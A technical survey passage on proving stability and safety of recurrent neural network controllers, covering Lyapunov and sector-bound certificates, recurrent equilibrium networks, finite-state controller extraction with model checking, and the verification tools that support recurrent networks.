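Yang and colleagues consider uncertainty only in the starting state and the initial estimate. They assume that the sensors have no noise and that the observer contains an exact model of the plant. If a real drone's mass differed slightly from the model's, an exact estimate would not stay exact. Noise has a similar effect. In the one-dimensional example, sensor errors of 0.01 can keep the estimation error as high as 0.014 forever. V could not then keep falling all the way to the goal, so the verifier would have to prove a weaker property, such as that the loop enters a small region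 around the goal and stays there.

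## Stability certificates for recurrent controllers

Yang and colleagues proved that their control loops with neural observers converge to a goal. The same kind of proof works for a recurrent policy, with the hidden state in place of the estimation error. Control engineers also have a version that replaces each tanh or ReLU with an inequality, which turns the proof into one convex optimisation problem without dividing the state space into regions.

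### What a stability proof guarantees

Let s = (x, h) be the joint state, measured from the target so that s = 0 there. As with the neural observers, the proof needs a Lyapunov function V that shrinks at every step:

V(F(s)) ≤ ρ² V(s), with ρ below 1.

For recurrent controllers, V is usually quadratic, V(s) = sᵀPs for some matrix P. The size of the joint state after t steps then satisfies

|s_t| ≤ √κ × ρᵗ × |s₀|,

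where κ is the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Engineers call such a loop exponentially stable.

A system can satisfy this bound and still crash. With κ = 100 and ρ = 0.98, the state may grow to almost ten times its initial size, and the bound takes 114 steps to fall back to the initial size. A bounded reachable set, like the ones Zhang and Xu compute, would show whether a drone can hit a wall within the horizon, but not whether it ever settles.

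A Lyapunov function also proves safety if its invariant set V ≤ c contains no unsafe state. For a quadratic V, this set is an ellipsoid, which may fit the safe region badly. But safety does not imply stability. The toy loop that swaps position and memory keeps x² + h² constant, so it stays bounded but never settles.

The region of attraction is the set of joint states from which the closed loop converges to the target. If V shrinks only near the target, the proof covers the largest set V ≤ c on which V shrinks. If the controller starts with zero memory, the only relevant starting states are those in this set with h = 0.

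### Sector bounds and integral quadratic constraints

A function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph runs between the lines αv and βv:

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0 for every v.

Both tanh and ReLU lie in the sector [0, 1]. A stability proof that uses only this bound must hold for every function in the sector, so it may fail even when the actual loop is stable.

For the plant x′ = 1.2x + u with the policy u = −tanh(x), the sector bound puts tanh(x) between 0 and x, so the next position is between 0.2x and 1.2x. A stability proof that uses only this bound fails because 1.2x is farther from zero than x. No proof could cover all positions, because the push never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a plant that starts more than about 5 from zero drifts away.

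For positions between −2 and 2, |tanh(x)| is at least 0.48|x|, which narrows the sector to [0.48, 1]. The next position is then between 0.2x and 0.72x, and V = x² proves convergence. The true region of attraction extends to about ±5.

Some parts of a loop, such as delays, do not satisfy an inequality at each moment but do satisfy one on a running total. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) has the form

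r₀ᵀMr₀ + r₁ᵀMr₁ + … + r_NᵀMr_N ≥ 0 for every N,

where M is a fixed matrix and a linear filter computes r from the component's inputs and outputs so far. For a one-step delay with input p and output q, q can exceed p at any moment, but the total of p² − q² is never negative. A proof based on an IQC covers every component that satisfies it, so an engineer can use one to describe parts of a plant that are only roughly known.

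### Restoring the certificate after each training step

Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, keep a recurrent controller certified throughout training. They write it as a linear system connected to a list of nonlinear functions:

- h′ = A h + B₁w + B₂o
- u = C₁h + D₁w + D₂o
- w = φ(v), where v = C₂h + D₃o

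With a linear plant, the joint state follows s′ = 𝒜s + ℬz, where z = 2φ(v) − v. For functions in the sector [0, 1], each entry of z is at most as large as the matching entry of v. The proof needs a matrix P and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for all s and z,

V(s′) − ρ²V(s) + Σ λᵢ(vᵢ² − zᵢ²) ≤ 0.

The sum is never negative for the real network, so V must decrease. If the network's weights are fixed, finding P and the λᵢ is a convex problem. During training, the weights are also unknown and multiply the other unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex.

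Gu and colleagues replace this condition with a stricter convex one built around the previous solution. For single numbers, the idea is to replace the curve 1/q with the line 2p − p²q, which touches the curve at q = 1/p and lies below it elsewhere. Each round of training then has three steps:

1. An ordinary policy-gradient step changes the weights to increase the reward, and may break the condition.
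2. A semidefinite program finds the nearest weights that satisfy it (the projection).
3. The method rebuilds the condition around the new P and λᵢ.

The next projection always has a solution, because the weights just found satisfy the rebuilt condition. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the network's size, and solving time usually grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the network's size would make each projection about 64 times slower. The finished controller would still run as fast as before.

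The six test plants were simulations:

| Plant | State variables | Measurements | Hidden state, tanh units | Guaranteed ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, linear | 2 | Angle | 16, 16 | 1 |
| Pendulum, nonlinear | 2 | Angle | 16, 16 | 1 |
| Cart with pole, linear | 4 | Position, angle | 16, 16 | 0.98 |
| Two-link pendulum, linear | 4 | Both angles | 16, 16 | 0.98 |
| Car in a lane, linear | 4 | Distance from lane edge, heading | 16, 16 | 0.98 |
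| Power grid with 10 generators, linear | 20 | 10 phases | 20, 20 | 0.98 |

The experiments finished within tens of minutes on a 36-core machine with 64 GB of memory. All plotted runs of the certified controllers converged. Controllers trained with ordinary policy gradient had some diverging runs on every plant except the car, which is stable without control.

The certified method has an advantage in this comparison because its projection uses the plant's equations, while ordinary policy gradient does not. On the cart, car and power grid, the certified controller reached its best reward after one step, so most of the gain there probably came from the plant model. A comparison with a linear controller that has memory would have shown what the network adds.

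The guarantees for the two pendulums are also weaker than "exponentially stable" implies. With ρ = 1, V may stay constant, as in the toy loop, so the proof does not guarantee convergence. For the nonlinear pendulum, the sector bound on the sine term is stated only for angles within 1.4 radians (80°) of upright, so the proof covers only starting states from which the pendulum provably stays in that range.

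The sector [0, 1] includes the zero function, so the proof must hold even if every tanh unit outputs zero. The controller's linear part must then stabilise the plant by itself. A plain tanh RNN has no such part, so it can never pass this test on an unstable plant such as an upright pendulum. Real motors raise a similar problem because they have a maximum torque, which the linear plant model omits.

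*Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) gives a convex stability condition that is equivalent to the original one when the plant is linear and the controller has as many hidden states as the plant has state variables. The test is still conservative because it uses a sector bound.

They tested controllers on a nonlinear pendulum that receives a new action every 0.02 seconds. A controller with 2 hidden states and 4 tanh units earned slightly more reward than a controller of Gu and colleagues' type with 2 hidden states and 8 units. The guaranteed rate was ρ = 0.999, so the bound on the state takes about 14 seconds to halve.

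### Guarantees for a region around the target

La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, prove stability only within an ellipsoid around the target, and compute how large the ellipsoid can be. Their recurrent network models the plant, and their controller is linear. The controller also accumulates the tracking error over time, which makes the global stability test impossible to pass.

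They give two regional tests. One compares each tanh with a function that equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. An older regional test exists for that function. The other narrows the sector, as in the tanh example above, and searches for the width that gives the largest ellipsoid.

La Bella and colleagues tried both tests on a simulated process that controls the acidity of a solution, with a 25-second time step. The first test gave larger ellipsoids but ran into numerical problems when the plant network had more than 3 states. The second found a solution at every size tried, up to 50 states. With either test, tuning the controller for better performance shrank the guaranteed region. They ran the tests on a laptop and do not report solving times.

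These tests could cover cases that the global test does not. They also apply to a plain tanh policy connected to a linear plant, even an unstable one, because that system has the same mathematical form as the loop for which the tests were derived. The policy's biases must first be absorbed by measuring all variables relative to the closed loop's equilibrium.

### Networks whose memory fades

A different approach is to guarantee a property of the controller alone. A network is incrementally input-to-state stable if, for any two runs a and b,

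|h_tᵃ − h_tᵇ| ≤ β(|h₀ᵃ − h₀ᵇ|, t) + γ(largest difference between their observations so far).

The first term fades to zero as t grows, and γ is zero when the observations are identical. This means the network gradually forgets its initial memory, and small differences in its inputs cause only small differences in its memory. Contraction, a related property, requires two runs with identical inputs to approach each other at least as fast as K × αᵗ, with α below 1.

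La Bella and colleagues cite work by Bonassi and others that gives sufficient conditions of this kind for LSTMs and GRUs. A simple condition for contraction follows from the LSTM equations given earlier. If two copies of a one-unit LSTM receive the same observations, the differences Δc and Δh between their memories satisfy

|Δc′| ≤ F|Δc| + k|Δh| and |Δh′| ≤ Q|Δc′| + r|Δh|.

If two runs of an LSTM receive the same inputs, the differences between their cell states and between their hidden states shrink to zero when Qk < (1 − F)(1 − r). Here F and Q are the largest values of the forget and output gates, and k and r grow with the recurrent weights.

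Suppose every gate input lies between −1 and 1. If all recurrent weights have size 0.2, the two sides of this condition are 0.21 and 0.26, so the memory fades. If they have size 0.3, the sides are 0.32 and 0.25, and the test is inconclusive. If the forget gate's input can reach 3, the weights must be below about 0.017 to pass. The test is therefore harder to pass for an LSTM that keeps information for a long time, which is often the reason for using one.

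Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, build contraction into the architecture. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has the same structure as Gu and colleagues' controller, except that the nonlinear units also feed each other within a time step:

w = φ(C₁h + D₁₁w + D₁₂o + b).

Because w appears on both sides, the network has to solve an equation at every step. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives a matrix inequality that guarantees both contraction and a unique solution for w.

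A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) can be trained with ordinary gradient descent, with no projection step to keep it contracting. For a memory of one number, h′ = ah + o, the engineer could write a = tanh(θ) and train θ, and the memory would fade for every value of θ. Revay and colleagues parameterize whole weight matrices in an equivalent way, so every network reached in training is contracting. They can also limit the network's Lipschitz constant. RENs include all stable linear systems and all deep feedforward networks as special cases.

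The Lipschitz limit can reduce accuracy. Revay and colleagues trained RENs to predict the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft on the ground. For the version whose units do not form cycles, the errors were:

| Imposed Lipschitz limit | Highest sensitivity found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

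The tightest limit nearly doubled the error. This is a prediction task, so the loss in a control task could be quite different.

### The Youla parameterisation

A contracting controller does not guarantee a stable closed loop. A policy that always outputs zero is contracting, yet the earlier plant x′ = 2x + u still diverges from any nonzero initial state. The Youla parameterisation connects the network so that the closed loop is stable whenever the network itself is stable.

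The engineer starts with an observer that predicts each measurement and a base controller that already stabilises the plant. The learned network, Q, receives only the prediction error and adds its output to the base controller's action.

The one-dimensional plant from the previous section, x′ = 1.2x + u, shows why this works. Its observer's error e halves at every step under any action. Let the action be u = −0.8x̂ + q, where x̂ is the estimate and q is the output of Q. The plant then follows

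x′ = 0.4x − 0.8e + q.

Because q does not affect e, Q cannot influence its own input. The error decays to zero, so the output of a contracting Q settles, and so does the plant. The plant settles at the target only if Q outputs zero when its input is zero.

This argument depends on an accurate plant model. Suppose the true plant is x′ = 1.3x + u and the observer still uses 1.2. The error now follows e′ = 0.5e − 0.1x, so Q is part of a feedback loop in which q affects x and x affects e. If Q multiplies the prediction error by 3, the loop is stable when the model is exact but unstable on this plant. A Lipschitz constant below 1.7 for Q would prevent this, so the limits that reduced accuracy in the F-16 test can protect against model error.

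Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, use a REN as Q and work out what the construction guarantees for different plants:

| Plant | Guarantee for the loop | Covers every controller with this guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, partly measured | Contracting and Lipschitz | Yes |
| Nonlinear, fully measured | Contracting and Lipschitz | Yes |
| Nonlinear, partly measured | Finite gain, a weaker form of stability | Yes |
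| Nonlinear, partly measured, with unknown disturbances | Contracting and Lipschitz for known inputs, bounded response to disturbances | Under extra conditions |

Robots and drones whose sensors don't measure the full state belong in the last row. For a nonlinear plant, the observer's error depends on the plant's state and the action, so disturbances can restore the feedback loop through Q. Two runs with slightly different gusts then stay within bounds but may drift apart.

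A stability guarantee also doesn't prove that a controller meets other limits. Revay and colleagues used a REN with 50 hidden states and 500 units as Q for a linear plant whose action had to stay between −5 and 5. The REN reacted strongly to small disturbances and gently to large ones, which a linear Q cannot do. Stability was guaranteed for all disturbances, but the design enforced the action limit only on a sample of them.

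*Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (2026) describes every controller that guarantees exponential stability near the target as linear feedback plus a learnable nonlinear Youla component.

### Certifying during training or afterwards

Training only within a certifiable family ensures that the final policy is certified. Every intermediate policy is certified too, which matters if training takes place on the plant itself. Revay and colleagues add that the most accurate checks for trained networks, based on mixed-integer and semidefinite programming, scale poorly. However, an engineer who verifies after training can choose any architecture and training method, and can prove safety limits as well as stability.

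Both approaches can reject good controllers. If a conservative test applied after training returns "unknown", the engineer can try a narrower sector or split the state space with a tool such as α,β-CROWN. The same test applied during training removes good controllers from the search without alerting the engineer. The published results do not show how much this reduces control performance, because none of the comparisons above gives a freely trained policy the same information about the plant.

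Neither approach removes the dependence on a plant model. Junnarkar and colleagues certified a controller with ρ = 0.9, but their plant model was a small neural network that had learned a pendulum's motion with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷. The controller also brought the true pendulum model upright from all 49 starting states they tried, though the proof does not cover that model. Verifying a controller after training is more flexible, because an engineer can repeat the verification for increasingly wide ranges of plants until it fails, and so measure the margin.

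If a policy is already trained, only methods that verify it after training apply directly. With the weights fixed, the sector-based condition becomes a convex test for any policy of the required form. The LSTM and GRU policies on the robot hand and the ten quadrotors do not have that form, because their gates multiply variables together. An engineer could instead train a certifiable network to imitate such a policy and prove that the imitation is stable, but would need to test its performance again.

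Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, use imitation in this way, though without a certificate. Their recurrent network copies a slow controller that combines an extended Kalman filter with repeated optimisation. Training also looks for a function V on the joint state that satisfies

τV(s_{t+2}) + V(s_{t+1}) − (1 + τ)V(s_t) ≤ −S(s_t),

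where S is positive away from the target. With τ = 1, V may go from 10 to 12 and then to 7, so it can rise for one step if it falls enough over two. With measurement noise, a relaxed version of the condition guarantees that the loop settles near the target. Xie and colleagues check it by sampling runs of a simulated chemical reactor, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not for every run.

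Gu, Junnarkar, Revay, La Bella, Xie, Barbara and their colleagues ran all their control experiments in simulation, so none of these experiments tested a certified recurrent neural controller on hardware, though one may exist elsewhere. Linear controllers with state estimators, by contrast, have long run on real machines with stability proofs for their linear plant models.

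## Replacing the network's memory with a finite-state controller

The methods described so far treat a recurrent network's memory as a list of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. If the memory had only a few possible values and the plant had finitely many states, a program could check every combination of the two. Several research groups therefore replace a trained network's hidden state with a small set of memory values and verify the resulting controller. The proof isn't limited to a fixed number of time steps, but it applies to the replacement controller and not to the original network.

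### Finite plants and finite controllers

The plant model in this work is usually a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has finite sets of states and actions, and a probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. The controller receives only an observation z = O(s), which can be the same for many states.

A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory nodes, one of which is the starting node. In node n with observation z, an action function α gives the probability of each action and an update function δ gives the probability of each next node. The node n takes the place of the hidden state h. Together, plant and controller form a Markov chain, a system that moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities:

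P(s′, n′ | s, n) = δ(n′ | n, z) × Σₐ α(a | n, z) T(s′ | s, a), where z = O(s).

A model checker, a program that analyses every state of a finite system, can then calculate the probability of reaching a goal by solving one linear equation per pair (s, n). It can also check unbounded properties, which no algorithm can always decide for recurrent networks.

Suppose the toy loop from the first section has only the positions 0, 1 and 2. Three memory nodes reproduce its policy exactly, which gives nine joint states. From position 1 with memory 0, the model checker finds only the two-step cycle described earlier, which proves that the plant never reaches position 2.

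*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) gives an example in which one node is not enough. The plant starts in one of three equally likely states that look the same to the controller, and it must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always chooses "up" succeeds with probability 1/3. A two-node controller can meet the requirement by alternating between "up" and "down".

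### Quantised bottlenecks

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract such a controller from a trained network in five steps:

1. They run the policy and record its hidden states.
2. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it. Every unit of the code must be −1, 0 or 1, so B units allow at most 3 to the power B codes.
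3. They insert the autoencoder where the hidden state passes from one time step to the next. If the actions change, they train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. They run the new network and list every code it visits, with the transitions between them.
5. They merge codes that lead to the same behaviour.

Before rounding, each code unit computes 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x). Its slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so units can settle at 0 more easily than with an ordinary tanh. A second autoencoder converts observations such as images, which also have too many possible values, to discrete codes.

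Koul and colleagues tested the method on six Atari video games, with policies that had a GRU layer of 32 units. In Pong, one extracted controller visited 373 codes, which merging reduced to three memory states, and it kept the perfect score of 21. Each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the Pong policy had not been using its memory. The Bowling policy played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen, and this sequence took 24 to 33 states to represent.

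Scores fell substantially in two games, from 773 to between 377 and 423 in Breakout and from 1,820 to between 1,040 and 1,430 in Space Invaders. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, which the extracted controller never did. Koul and colleagues trace the losses to rare situations that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. This is a serious weakness for safety work because dangerous situations are often rare too.

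### Extract, check, improve and repeat

Carr and colleagues built a loop around this method. They train an LSTM policy on example runs, extract a finite-state controller from it, and combine the controller with the POMDP. A model checker then calculates the probability that the combination satisfies the specification. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) describes the loop in more detail.

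If the probability is too low, the model checker's results show which pairs of plant state and memory node are responsible. The method then measures the entropy of the controller's action probabilities at these pairs, which is 0 if the controller always picks the same action and 1 if it picks all actions equally often. High average entropy suggests that the network hasn't learned which action to take, so the method generates new training runs that start from the failing states. Low entropy suggests that the network has learned a definite choice but the controller has too little memory, so the method adds a unit to the code. (One passage in the 2020 paper reverses this rule.) In the example with three identical-looking states, the "always up" controller has entropy 0, so the method adds memory and finds the two-node solution.

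The benchmarks are small grid worlds. In Maze and Grid, the controller has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. In Navigation, it has to reach a goal without hitting fixed obstacles or a randomly moving one. The standard solvers, PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP, compute near-optimal policies directly from the model. All methods ran on a 2.3 GHz machine with a 12 GB memory limit.

| Benchmark | Plant states | Memory nodes | Result | Seconds | Best standard solver |
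|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(5) | 23 | 3 | 13.29 steps | 160 | 12.04 steps, 134 seconds |
| Grid, 5 × 5 | 25 | 9 | 5.91 steps | 250 | 5.42 steps, 2 seconds |
| Grid, 25 × 25 | 625 | 16 | 35.32 steps | 6,514 | Out of memory |
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 256 | 8 | 0.92 probability | 160 | 0.93 probability, 1,035 seconds |
| Navigation, 5 × 5 | 625 | 8 | 0.95 probability | 312 | Out of memory |
| Navigation, 20 × 20 | 160,000 | 9 | 0.98 probability | 8,173 | Out of memory |

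According to the 2020 abstract, the results are within 2% of the optimum, but the results for Maze(5) and the 5 × 5 Grid are about 10% and 9% worse than the solver's values. The gain in scale is clearer. In the longer article, a 30 × 30 Navigation problem produced a Markov chain with about 4 million states and took 17 hours. The 40 × 40 version exceeded the time limit of 100,000 seconds.

Model checking took only 2.2 of the 312 seconds on the 5 × 5 Navigation problem, while training took 206. Extra memory usually stopped helping once the controller had six to eight nodes.

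The loop did worst on RockSample, in which a rover can test rocks before deciding whether to drill. With five rocks, it earned 15.0 on average, compared with 19.2 for a standard solver. Carr and colleagues generate their training runs with a policy that sees the full state and so never needs to test a rock. The network therefore has no examples of gathering information to learn from.

### Larger models and uncertain plants

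Recent work instead trains the network by reinforcement learning and changes how the memory is made finite. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of code units. Their extraction network chooses directly among N memory nodes, where the user sets N. They then query it for every combination of node and observation, so the controller's table is complete, whereas a table built only from recorded runs lacks entries for transitions that never occurred.

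They extracted controllers with three nodes from policies with 32 LSTM units and compared them with SAYNT, a leading POMDP solver. Training took about 23 minutes and extraction 2 to 8 minutes on a Ryzen 7 processor with 32 GB of memory, and SAYNT had 30 minutes. Higher values are better, and the last three rows are probabilities of reaching a goal:

| Benchmark | Plant states | Network, simulated | Extracted controller, verified | SAYNT, verified |
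|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Extraction cost little here, but three nodes may be enough partly because the observations are so informative. The evade benchmark has 158,000 different ones.

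A single POMDP also requires the engineer to know every probability exactly. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, let each probability lie in an interval. They extract a controller from a recurrent network, calculate the controller's exact worst-case cost over all the intervals, and retrain the network on the plant that produced that cost.

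Hudák and colleagues do something similar for finite families of up to 12,000 plants. On the three benchmarks with the most plant states (44,000 to 262,000), their controllers beat an earlier method, rfPG, by a wide margin, though on two of these rfPG could handle only a single memory node. On the two benchmarks with the fewest states, rfPG did better. Finite memory visibly hurt performance in these tests. In one benchmark, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved, but disappeared when the extraction network was given a continuous memory.

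### Learning an automaton to find errors

An inaccurate extracted model can still be useful, provided someone tests its predictions on the original network. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to networks that accept or reject sequences of symbols. The specification is a finite automaton that describes which sequences the network may accept.

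The method uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by running the network on sequences it chooses. Whenever L* proposes an automaton, a model checker searches for a sequence that the automaton accepts and the specification forbids. If it finds one, the method runs the network on that sequence. If the network also accepts it, the network violates the specification and the search ends. Otherwise the automaton was wrong, and L* uses the sequence to correct it.

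If the proposed automaton satisfies the specification, the method searches random sequences for any that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. It returns any such sequence to L*. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds, but this guarantee is only statistical. With the settings used in the tests, it means 99.95% confidence that a random sequence has less than a 0.05% chance of being one that the specification forbids and the network accepts.

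Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods on 138 specifications, with a limit of ten minutes each. The networks were LSTMs that had learned random automata with up to 30 states, and each LSTM had 20 hidden units per automaton state.

| Method | Average seconds | Specifications with an error found | Average length of the failing sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 | 122 | 111 |
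| Extract an automaton, then check it | 444 | 30 | 7 |
| Property-directed search | 21 | 109 | 11 |

Random testing found the most errors, but the directed search has the advantages of speed and short counterexamples. Its final automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319 for the method that extracts an automaton first. The automaton can also reveal a pattern behind an error. In 81 of the 109 cases, the failing sequence passed through a loop, and repeating the loop produced more failures.

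These networks are classifiers, and a guarantee about random sequences may not hold for the observations in a control loop. Khmelnitsky and colleagues leave control loops to future work.

### When the proof covers the original network

Carr and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees for the extracted controller "do not directly carry over" to the network. For example, the counting policy from the section on invariants outputs 0 for 100 steps and then pushes harder and harder. An extraction from 100-step runs would give a one-node controller that always outputs 0. A model checker would correctly prove that this controller keeps the plant at 0 forever, but the network would push the plant away from 0 after the first 100 steps.

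The simplest solution is to deploy the extracted controller. The proof then applies to the software that runs on the machine, and any loss of performance is known in advance.

To keep the network, an engineer has to prove that it agrees with the extracted controller. If both are deterministic, it is enough to find a set H_n of hidden states for each node n such that:

- the network's initial hidden state is in the set for the starting node;
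- for every observation z that can occur in node n, the network's update takes every hidden state in H_n into the set for the controller's next node;
- for the same observations, the network chooses the controller's action from every hidden state in H_n.

Together, these sets form an inductive invariant over the continuous memory. For example, suppose the observation is always 0 or 1, the hidden state starts at 0 and follows h′ = 0.2h + 0.8o, and the policy pushes whenever h′ is above 0.5. The hidden state lies between 0 and 0.2 after an observation of 0, and between 0.8 and 1 after an observation of 1. A two-node controller that remembers the latest observation therefore always chooses the same action as the policy, although the hidden state can take infinitely many values.

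None of the extraction studies above proves agreement in this way. They compare scores, values or samples, and two controllers can have equal average scores but fail in different situations.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) analyse the original network instead and obtain only a statistical result. For a given plant state, they sample hidden states at random and discard those that a trained classifier labels as impossible in real runs. They then measure how many of the rest lead to an unwanted action, such as moving into an obstacle.

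On a 4 × 4 grid with a GRU of 4 units, the sampling method gave an unwanted share of 1.42% in 0.03 seconds, and a method based on linear bounds gave 1.43% in 216 seconds. Without the classifier the estimate was 23.87%, so most of the apparent failures came from hidden states that the policy never reaches. On a 16 × 16 grid with 12 units, the linear method timed out after 45 minutes, and the sampling method gave 0.79% with a tolerance of 2.61 percentage points. That result is consistent with both a policy that never fails and one that fails in 3% of cases. The tolerance also depends on the classifier being as accurate on the sampled hidden states as on its validation data.

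### From finite models to continuous plants

A pendulum or a drone has infinitely many states. An engineer can divide its state space into cells and treat each cell as one state, but different points in a cell may then move to different cells. Suppose a plant moves 0.5 to the right at every step and the cells have width 1. A plant in the cell between 0 and 1 may stay there or enter the next cell, depending on its position. A sound model has to allow both at every step, so it cannot be used to prove that the plant ever leaves the cell, although the real plant leaves within two steps. A model that follows only the midpoint of each cell avoids this problem but is unsound.

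Describing such cells with probability intervals can require an interval from 0 to 1, as it does for the transition in this example. Galesloot and colleagues rule out that interval because they require every possible transition to have a probability above zero.

The number of cells is a greater obstacle. A drone's position, orientation and velocities are 12 numbers, so dividing each number's range into only ten intervals gives a trillion cells, about two million times the number of states in the largest model that Hudák and colleagues checked. If a neural network turns continuous observations into symbols, as in the Atari tests, the verifier also has to prove which symbols each cell can produce. Marzari and Marchesini likewise restrict their method to discrete states and observations, and suggest dividing continuous spaces into cells as future work.

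A finite memory could still help without a grid. For a pendulum with a three-node controller, a reachability tool could keep a separate two-dimensional set of plant states for each node, whereas a policy with 32 recurrent units needs sets in 34 dimensions. However, the tool would have to split a set whenever its states produce observations that lead to different next nodes, and the number of pieces could grow at every step.

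## What current tools accept and how far they reach in a realistic loop

Verifying a recurrent policy in closed loop requires software that can read the network and connect it to a plant, and few programs do both. Of the ten compared here, only RNSVerify, Vern (the code of Hosseini and colleagues) and the research code of Zhang and Xu have been used to analyse recurrent controllers in closed loop. Their published tests use small, plain ReLU networks. The larger general-purpose tools can analyse recurrent networks on their own or feedforward controllers in a loop, but their developers do not describe analysing recurrent controllers in a loop.

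### Support in ten tools

The evidence comes from published experiments and from developers' descriptions in two annual competitions, ARCH-COMP and VNN-COMP. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2025) and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describe ARCH-COMP's category for neural controllers in closed loop. VNN-COMP tests networks in open loop, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports its latest results. In the table, "not established" means that this evidence does not show whether a tool offers the feature, though the tool's manual or code may still show that it does. The two loop columns list the kinds of network that each tool handles in each setting.

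| Tool | Plain RNN | LSTM or GRU | Open loop | Closed loop | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | Yes | Not established | Feedforward, recurrent | Feedforward | 2026 (open loop), 2025 (closed loop) |
| CORA | Not established | Not established | Feedforward | Feedforward | 2026 |
| JuliaReach | Not established | Not established | Feedforward | Feedforward | 2026 |
| POLAR-Express | Not established | Not established | Not established | Feedforward | No current evidence |
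| Verisig | Not established | Not established | Not established | Feedforward | No current evidence |
| α,β-CROWN with auto_LiRPA | Yes | Yes, in auto_LiRPA | Feedforward, recurrent | Feedforward | 2026 |
| Marabou | Not established | Not established | Feedforward | Not established | No current evidence |
| RNSVerify | One recurrent layer | No | Recurrent | Recurrent | 2019 |
| Vern | Yes | Not tested | Not established | Feedforward, recurrent | 2025 |
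| Zhang and Xu's code | Yes | No | Not established | Recurrent | 2026 |

NNV comes close to covering the whole problem, but its developers list recurrent networks and neural control systems as separate features. For nonlinear plants, NNV relies on CORA and on HyST, a program that translates plant models between formats.

CROWN-Reach, which comes from the same developers as α,β-CROWN, analyzes closed loops. It bounds the policy with auto_LiRPA, which accepts recurrent networks, and the plant with Taylor models. It therefore has the parts needed for a recurrent controller, but its published tests use only feedforward ones. The hidden state would still have to be added to the sets that it carries from step to step.

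RnnVerify, the invariant-based tool of Jacoby and colleagues, verifies recurrent networks by passing snapshot networks to Marabou. Vern's mathematical framework allows LSTMs, but Hosseini and colleagues tested it only on plain RNNs.

### What the competitions contain

ARCH-COMP's neural category has no recurrent controllers. Sasaki and colleagues define its controllers as feedforward networks that receive the plant's state. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks, the same 12 as the year before. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs.

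One benchmark, VerticalCAS, does have memory, though not in a recurrent network. It advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It consists of nine small ReLU networks, and the previous advice determines which one runs next. This makes it a finite-state controller with nine memory nodes, like the extracted controllers in the previous section.

Even this simple memory required special treatment. CORA and JuliaReach do not support several controllers in discrete time, so their developers wrote custom algorithms for this case. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that only one piece of advice is possible, so it doesn't have to follow several networks at once. All three also limited the pilot's response to one acceleration per step, although the full benchmark allows up to three.

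VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 tools, 3,618 individual problems and 30 benchmarks, up from 25 benchmarks the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Ladner and colleagues give the network type for 25 of the 30 benchmarks in 2026, and none of these is recurrent. They don't give it for the other five, which include two variants of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, a cruise-control problem and a benchmark called smart_turn_multimodal.

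### Whether the file formats can carry state

ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging trained networks, can store a recurrent network in two ways. One is to use its built-in RNN, LSTM and GRU operators, which process a whole sequence in one call, with optional inputs for the initial memory and outputs for the final memory. The GRU operator has a setting that selects between the two versions of the reset gate. The other way is to export a single step as an ordinary network that takes (o, h, c) and returns (u, h′, c′).

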